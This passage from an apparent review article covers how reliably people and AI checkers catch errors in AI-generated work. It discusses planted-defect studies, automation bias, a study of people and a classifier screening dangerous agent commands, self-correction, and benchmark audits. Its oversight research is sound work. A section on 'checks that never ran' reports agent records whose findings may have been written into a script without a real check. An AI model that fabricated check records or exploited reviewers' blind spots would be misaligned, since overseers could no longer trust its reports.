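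The 9% figure is also odd because participants who had not yet reached the visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects. Against that baseline, 50% is a modest improvement and 9% is a large drop. If the failure had made people alert and the correct task had only restored their usual trust, they should have fixed about 39% again, or roughly four defects out of 11. They fixed one, which suggests that chance or harder tasks contributed. A larger experiment would need to vary the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent defect, using the same defects at each distance.

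### Judging an AI's tests instead of its code

Some researchers have proposed that people review something shorter than the code, such as assertions. An *assertion* is a line that stops the program with an error if a required condition is false. For the median function, an assertion might require that at least half of the numbers are no greater than the answer. A reviewer who can confirm that the assertions set the right conditions can then leave the computer to check them.

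*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether people can check assertions generated by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. The participants were 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what the function should do and an assertion about its result. The programmers were told to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately.

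The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which means they accepted about 51% of the incorrect ones. Random guessing would accept half of each, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

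The largest gap was on a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The faulty assertion kept the repeats from the first list and expected 1, 1, so it would have rejected the right answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. The gap was reversed on a function about matching brackets, where 82% caught the bad assertion but only 18% recognised the good one, so a habit of agreeing with the AI can't be the whole explanation.

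Participants took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted a bad assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one. A second study, in which ten developers talked through their reasoning, helps explain the difference. The developers often compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This worked well when a requirement was missing, as when an assertion omitted the rule that three numbers must be whole. It works less well when every piece seems to be there and the fault lies in how the pieces fit together. Developers who decided an assertion was wrong had often built an example that would break it, but mostly to confirm a doubt they already had. The participants who missed the refund defect had a similar difficulty, since a test that exposes a fault is easy to write once someone suspects the fault.

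Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, much as AI tools usually supply an explanation with their output. Comments that matched the assertion exactly did not reliably make programmers more accurate than no comment at all, although the researchers had expected explanations to help. When comments left out part of the condition, programmers were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

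Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, unlike in the experiment with the refund defect. The assertions were short, and judging them may depend more on careful reasoning than on knowing how programs usually fail. They came from models in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and the wrong ones were on average slightly more complicated than the right ones. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but Kaufman and Murali argue that the limits they found are those of human readers and would also apply to people reviewing newer models' work. That seems plausible if the newer models' mistakes are equally subtle, but they don't establish how subtle those mistakes are.

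### Questions that colleagues ask each other

People might simply be bad at checking anyone's code. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) bears on this, though it planted no errors. Nineteen computer science students at Saarland University spent 45 minutes adding features to a small password manager. Twelve worked in six pairs, and the other seven each worked alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud.

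The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and classified how each one ended. One category was *trust*, in which the person accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, saying something like "Fine with me". Episodes ended this way more than twice as often with Copilot as between two people. People working in pairs were more likely to keep asking until they understood. They also wandered off the subject, and an eighth of their episodes ended with the original question forgotten, which almost never happened with Copilot. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, the professor whose group ran the study, attributes the difference to "a certain degree of complacency".

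Other explanations are possible. A person working alone will naturally explain less than someone whose partner is waiting for a reply. The version of Copilot in the study mainly offered suggestions, so asking it a quick question was awkward. The researchers also counted 336 episodes from only 13 sessions, and episodes from the same session resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 336 independent episodes would. Trust in Copilot was also sometimes justified, as when it reminded some students to save changes to the database, a step they might have forgotten. The study gives reason to think that people question an AI less than they question a colleague, but it did not measure how many errors people missed as a result.

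Effort may be another reason why people stop early. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks, sometimes without AI and sometimes using the same model through different interfaces. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, AI assistance reduced the workload and made the work faster and more accurate. But stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and an index of verification work partly accounted for the rise. The researchers built the index from traces such as failed runs, pauses, rewriting and switching between windows.

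*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when programmers were trying to understand code, regardless of the amount of code or their experience. It attributes the increase to programmers having to compare what the AI says with their own understanding, in addition to the original task. The two studies need not conflict, because an AI that writes code removes some of the work, while an AI that explains code leaves the reader with both the code and an explanation to check. Reviewing is closer to the second case. Neither study shows whether the people who were more tired missed more errors.

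### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which an outside research company paid 1,053 people to work with the agent in a test environment. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The participants knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the request did no damage.

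People refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic uses in place of permission requests in its "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

A person would have added little as a second check on the classifier. The classifier let 116 commands through, and people refused only six of them, so the two checks together would have let through 110, a fall from 11.0% to 10.4%. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The human and automated checks therefore had correlated errors, apparently because the commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people. People who knew that the classifier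 had already passed a command might behave differently.

The decline over the session is consistent with habituation, but fatigue and growing trust in the agent would also produce it. The decline might also reflect differences between people. Careful readers take longer on each request, so the participants who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many participants were in the late group or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

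The setting could push the result in either direction. Participants were not working on their own projects and had no data to lose, so they had little reason to read a permission request closely, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Their background also matters, because someone unused to command lines might not recognise a command that would wipe a disk. The article describes them as professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes them as developers.

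Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when announcing that most of its subscribers would move from permission requests to the classifier, which makes the agent faster and more attractive to use. An outside company ran the sessions, which helps, but Anthropic chose what to measure and report. It did not report how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

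Even if the 89% is accurate, it concerns whether an action is safe, which is a narrower question than whether an output is correct. In almost any project, a command that deletes a production database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it. The code that ignored refunds was wrong because it didn't do what the task required, but it contained nothing dangerous that would lead a classifier looking for destructive commands to flag it. The human figure is also hard to apply to reviewing outputs, because a permission request interrupts work the person wants to finish, whereas they at least asked for the output of a finished task.

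### Recruiters, radiologists and physicians

Outside programming, most experiments give people a recommendation and record what they decide. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés, and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, in a book passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, explains that the résumés drew on an international test of adult skills. Each judgement could therefore be compared with a measured ability.

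Dell'Acqua compared better and worse algorithms because his theory predicted that a better one could lead to worse decisions. Mollick reports that recruiters with high-quality AI put in less effort and did worse than those with low-quality AI or no AI.

A better AI could lead to worse decisions if its users caught a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak AI is wrong 20% of the time and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, leaving 8% of the final decisions wrong. If a better AI is wrong 10% of the time, its users would do worse only if they caught fewer than 20% of its errors. That is possible, but a drop in the share of errors caught becomes less likely to cancel out the benefit as AI improves. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, even people who approved everything would do better than the weak AI's careful reviewers. The recruiters' results are therefore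 a warning about modest improvements in AI, but they do not show that employers should choose a worse system.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image is. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Since no group saw errors from the start, the experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions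 contributed to the drop in accuracy.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each physician was in, and they gave credit for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

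Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger still.

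The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points in its main result combine two effects. A physician given a wrong recommendation loses the help that a right one would have given and may also be misled. The radiologists' figures have the same problem, since their good scores came on images where the suggestion was right. A radiologist who would have read half the images correctly unaided could have produced both scores without being unusually gullible.

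An experiment on management consultants did include people working without AI. The Boston Consulting Group helped design a problem that the AI would get wrong, combining a tricky statistical question with misleading data. According to Mollick, consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI only 60–70% of the time. The AI's advice clearly did harm here, as it did in the prescribing experiment described earlier. But the designers had searched for a task that the AI would fail, and had some trouble finding one, so an employer can't use the result to estimate how often such tasks come up.

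### From a miss rate to errors in ordinary work

Researchers know how many errors they planted, so they can calculate the share that reviewers missed, which they can't do from ordinary review records. The miss rates in these experiments are high, but they come from very different tasks.

| Experiment | How often errors appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 tasks in 6 | 61% not fixed |
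| Kaufman and Murali, wrong assertions | About half of assertions | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions | 12 images in 50 | 55–80%, depending on experience |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | Once per session | 86% |

The experiment with the rarest errors had the highest miss rate. This agrees with the research on rare targets but supports it only weakly, because people also had quite different tasks in each experiment.

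Estimating how often approved work is wrong in a real workplace requires knowing both how often errors occur there and how often reviewers miss them. The experimenters chose how often errors appeared, so their results don't show how often they occur in a real workplace.

The researchers also chose which errors to plant. In the earlier example, a check cost $20 and an undetected error cost $2,000. Someone who would catch 75% of errors, as participants did with the refund defect, should check whenever more than about 1.3% of outputs contain an error. Someone who would catch 8%, as with the back-to-back classes, should check only when more than 12% do. Both defects came from the same experiment, but a different group of 12 people faced each one. An average over six defects depends heavily on which six the researchers picked, and they picked ones that would pass the checks. Many real mistakes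 are more obvious, and some are so obscure that nobody would think to plant them.

Laboratory tasks differ from real work in several other ways, some of which may help people catch errors and some of which may make them miss more. Errors are usually more common in laboratory tasks than at work, which should make people better at noticing them. Volunteers may also suspect a trick, as some did in the second round of the coding experiment. But they have less to lose than someone whose name is on the code or who is treating a patient, and they are often working on unfamiliar material. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low stakes and so did not seem worth the effort. Because it is uncertain whether laboratory miss rates are too high or too low, they cannot be adjusted to give workplace rates.

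Making planted errors as rare as a reliable AI's real ones greatly increases the number of outputs participants must review. To estimate a miss rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 planted errors. That takes about 290 outputs if one in three contains an error, but more than 19,000 if one in 200 does. Anthropic's study avoided this problem by planting a single dangerous command in each of a thousand sessions, which kept the error rare for every participant but gave enough cases for a precise average. Because each person met the command only once, the study cannot show how anyone's checking changes over months of working with an AI that is nearly always right.

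## Experiments on AI systems checking their own and each other's work

The classifier in Anthropic's study only had to recognise dangerous commands. To measure how well AI checkers judge whether work is correct, researchers give them work that can be scored some other way, then count the errors they catch and the good work they reject or spoil.

### Asking a model to look again

By 2023, several papers had reported that a language model could improve its answers just by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, told it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked the question again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.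 On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

Some of the earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model got another try only if its answer was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues followed the same procedure, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Even random guessing improves under these rules, because each wrong guess eliminates an option. The procedure also has little practical use, since anyone who already has the answer key has little need for the model.

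Other gains came from unfair comparisons. Having several copies of a model debate an answer improved maths scores, but a majority vote did better with the same number of responses (88.2% against 83.0% with nine responses). In a writing task, the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the original request. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the request, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

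Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out what the published GPT-4 totals imply about individual answers. In the sample of 200 maths problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of review. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review corrected at most nine and changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. With the answer key, GPT-4 reached 195, so it corrected exactly four answers and made no right answers wrong. Protecting the right answers made at least as much difference as correcting the wrong ones.

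### Replacing the model's verdict with a reliable one

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's checks of its own work with those of a sound verifier, an ordinary program that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The tasks were to combine four numbers to make 24 (the Game of 24), to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, and to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, in a standard version (Blocksworld) and a disguised one (Mystery Blocksworld). If the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

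| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, "right" or "wrong" only | Same question asked up to 25 times, sound verifier | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 97% |

Self-checking lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and the system then moved on to worse attempts. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan, accepting only two of 397 wrong plans and three of 103 correct ones. Its verdicts were correct 79.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

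The detail of the feedback mattered less than its reliability. Telling GPT-4 what its first mistake was, instead of only that its answer was wrong, raised the Blocksworld score from 60% to 87% but made almost no difference on the other tasks. Repeating the original question without feedback worked about as well, provided the sound verifier determined when to stop.

Most work has no such verifier, but a model can still consult outside sources. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let models check their answers with a search engine or by running code, and compared the results with the same procedure without tools. On one set of general-knowledge questions, ChatGPT's score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with searches and to 55.2% without. On another set, which required combining facts, its score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with searches and barely changed without them.

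Running code added less. ChatGPT wrote programs to solve school maths problems, and its score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the tool and to 77.0% without it. On a different set of maths problems, an older model lost 3.3 points whether or not it had the tool. A search can supply a fact the model lacks, but a program that runs and prints a believable wrong number gives little sign of the error. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found a similar pattern when models revised their programs over several rounds. The models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but had difficulty with logical errors.

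*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, concluded that self-correction works when models have reliable outside feedback or large-scale training in self-correction. It found no convincing case of prompting alone working, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction. Kamoi told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Self Correction in Large Language Models*, that the bottleneck is detecting the error.

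### When another round helps

A round of self-correction turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe this as a feedback loop in which the model is both the controller and the thing controlled. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong answers that a round puts right, and the *error-introduction rate* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If Acc is the accuracy before the round, another round helps only if

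correction rate / error-introduction rate > Acc / (1 − Acc)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, so the ratio must exceed 9. There are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and a round fixes 20% of the wrong answers, which is 20 answers. Accuracy still rises slightly if the round also spoils 2% of the right answers, which is 18, but it falls if the round spoils 3%, which is 27.

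The requirement rises steeply as models become more accurate. Reitich, who derives the same condition, notes that the share of wrong answers fixed must be more than 3 times the share of right answers spoiled at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, even a round that fixed every wrong answer would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 right answers.

Repeating the round also has a limit. If the two rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With rates of 20% and 2%, that is 90.9%, so a model that starts at 90% would gain less than a percentage point, however many rounds it runs. The gain may be even smaller, because the errors left after the first round are probably harder to correct.

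Liu and Meng tested seven models on three sets of reasoning questions. Self-correction raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.4 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 points, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only models with an error-introduction rate below about 0.5% avoided a loss. So the 2023 finding no longer holds for every model, but newer models don't always self-correct better, since GPT-5 lost accuracy while the older o3-mini gained it.

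The researchers also changed the prompt for GPT-4o-mini to make it verify its answer first. Its error-introduction rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The new prompt protected right answers, much as the answer key had in the earlier studies, but the small gain suggests that it fixed very few wrong ones.

More accurate models may also be worse at fixing the errors they still make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5. At 94% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 15.7 to 1, so self-correction would lower the DeepSeek model's accuracy if it spoiled more than about 1% of its right answers. The 16.7% figure is imprecise because such an accurate model makes few errors, but it makes sense that the remaining errors would be hard ones.

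### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the checker may help if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

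These numbers matter most for a checker that compares the output with its own answer, since it will approve any error it shares with the model that produced the output. The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Any mistakes in the answer key would also count as shared errors and would make accurate models look especially alike.

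After allowing for other factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but only by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. Switching to another company's model therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

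Earlier research had found that AI judges favour their own outputs, and a common response was to use a different model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. The researchers' measure subtracts chance agreement, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

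Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more similar models were often also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

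A judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself, even if it doesn't recognise its own style. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked them wrong on questions that they had answered correctly and it had not.

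### Swapping the writer and the checker

A coding agent from one company can now check a change written by another company's agent. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The checker saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. The researchers used hidden tests to determine which programs passed. The last two columns of the table apply the threshold to the study's counts.

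| Writer | Checker | Passed before | Passed after | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Ratio of rates | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 2.4 | 10.6 |

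GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by almost 13 points without running them, which contradicts the general claim of 2023. But the same ratio of 8.8 would not have been enough for Claude's drafts, which were mostly right already. Claude spent more than twice as long on its first drafts, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already caught most of the errors it could have found on a second reading. Having Claude write the code cost about half as much as having it check GPT-5.5's drafts, and slightly more programs passed.

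The harmful changes were often rewrites. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a moving median with one that failed the hidden tests. Most code checkers used at work leave comments instead of replacing the program, so a person can ignore a bad suggestion. The results in the table apply more directly to agents that act on each other's criticism without a person in between.

Claude was both a different model and a better one, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Reitich found a similar asymmetry with two weaker models on arithmetic problems. Showing Llama a solution by Mistral lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, while showing Mistral a solution by Llama raised Mistral's from 34.6% to 85.2%.

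In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) looked only at error detection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then inserted five errors into each. In the main comparison, one check by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), whereas two checks by Claude found 64 (43%). But two checks by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Here too, the advantage may have come from using a better checker rather than a different one.

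On their own, the two checks in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors. If their successes had been unrelated, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found about 96. Both actually found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. The second check still helped, but by less than independence would imply.

Two features of the experiment could distort this comparison. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors per set of checks, and the main comparison used its best set. The scoring program also matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reports in that set were in English, so Claude may have found errors that the program did not credit. Mixed pairs also did better in the other sets, finding at least 45% of the errors while pairs of Claude checks found at most 43%, but all of the sets had the same scoring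 problem.

Claude was not significantly better at checking its work in a new session than in the session where it had written it. A second pass in the original session made the results worse.

### False alarms from current checkers

An experiment by Jin and Chen (2026) suggested that newer models might reject good answers, as GPT-4 did. Models asked only for a verdict on short programs rejected 42% of the correct ones on average, and models also asked to explain and fix the code rejected 61%. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Scored in the original way, these models rejected 15% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 20% when also asked to explain and fix the code.

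Many of the programs behind the remaining false alarms did have defects. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one checker had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix, and confirmed defects in 77 of them. A checker had correctly named 29 of the 39 defects that earlier checks in the study had missed. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% when checkers gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in the programs that checkers had rejected. Some of the defects appear only at extreme values, such as integers too large for the program to store. If programs with these defects count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

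The checkers missed about 1% of the faulty programs. When they correctly rejected a program, 93% of their proposed fixes passed the tests, though only 85% did where the tests were strictest. Of their fixes to correct programs, 29% broke the program or did not run.

Most of a checker's warnings can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low, when errors are rare. Suppose a checker with the 5.9% rate examines 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. It will flag about 99 faulty programs and 53 good ones. If only ten are faulty, it will flag those ten and about 58 good ones, so about 85% of its warnings will be wrong.

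These conditions are also very favourable for a checker. The programs were short, the requirements were written down, and many of the problems had been public since 2021, so the models may have seen solutions during training. In Song's experiment, the checkers were somewhat older and the work was more varied. A single check by GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. The model had the original request, but a missing function leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong.

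False alarms also vary greatly between models. Farrag cites a 2026 study of twelve current models checking hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. A buyer who compared only the share of errors caught would see little difference between them.

For factual claims, finding an error and correcting it can be separate problems. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains after a system flags claims and has a model redo them:

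remaining error = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

Here e is the initial error rate, d is the chance of detecting a wrong claim, and r is the chance of then correcting it. The second part covers the damage to correct claims, where f is the chance of flagging a correct claim and b is the chance of then making it wrong.

Suppose 20% of claims are wrong, and a checker detects 90% of the errors and raises no false alarms. If the checker supplies the correct value from a reference and the model repairs 80% of the flagged claims, 5.6% of claims remain wrong. If the checker only flags the error, the model has to guess. For an obscure fact it never learned, it might be right 5% of the time, which leaves 19.1% wrong. Even perfect detection would reduce that only to 19%. A person who receives the warning can still look the fact up, so a flag without a correction is more useful to a reviewer than to an automatic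 correction loop.

### Checks that never ran

A record of a check does not always show that the check took place, as Song found when auditing the experiment's records. Claude's checks had run through a coding agent, which copied the findings into files without keeping the original output. In one set of 30 checks, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not tell whether the findings had been copied from real checks or written directly into the script, so Song left that set out of the analysis. The checks by GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini models had records of the model requested, the time and the duration.

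People make the same kind of mistake. In the experiment that Farrag repeated, one set of tests defined the conditions each program had to meet but never checked them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag made the tests run, none of the 252 passed.

Neither case shows how often agents falsely claim to have run checks. Measuring that would require comparing their claims with a log the agents did not write.

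## Audits of AI work that had already passed its checks

An audit takes work that has passed one check, applies a stricter one and counts the failures. Nobody plants the errors, so the audit measures mistakes that the AI made in the course of its work. But its result also depends on how good the stricter check is. Suppose the audit rejects a share R of the outputs. Let w be the share that are really wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the stricter check catches, and f the share of correct outputs that it rejects by mistake. Then

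R = w × s + (1 − w) × f

If an audit rejects 20% of outputs and makes no mistakes, 20% of the outputs are wrong. At the same rejection rate, 40% are wrong if the audit never rejects correct work but catches only half of the errors, and about 11% are wrong if it catches every error but also rejects 10% of correct outputs.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Several audits use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) of 500 problems from the histories of open-source Python projects. Each task gives the AI an *issue*, which is a fault report or change request, and the project's code from that time. The AI writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to resolve the issue. The task counts as solved if the patch passes tests taken from the project.

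In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether the people who run such projects would accept the patches. It paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work.

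The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated the other 32% as noise in the reviewing and adjusted for it by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Using the adjusted rate, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, a share METR summarizes as "roughly half".

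The adjustment is rough because it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches by mistake as often as good human ones. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look too large. On the other hand, METR told them the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them check less carefully for faults. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which would normally count against a pull request.

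Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but also because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so a rejected patch may still be correct. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in more of its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. The 24-point gap therefore includes both defects the tests missed and style problems, and better style alone would shrink it.

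METR does not present the gap as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The newest model dated from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but that trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release. The tests seldom rejected good work. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue.

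Maintainers can also miss defects, especially when they read code without running the project's automatic checks. The study did not test whether the patches they accepted were correct.

### Stronger tests for the same patches

An audit that uses stronger tests doesn't depend on judgements about style. *What's in a Benchmark?*, a 2026 study of SWE-bench, summarises two early audits of this kind. One examined 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. The other examined only passing patches from three systems and found that 7.8% were incorrect on average.

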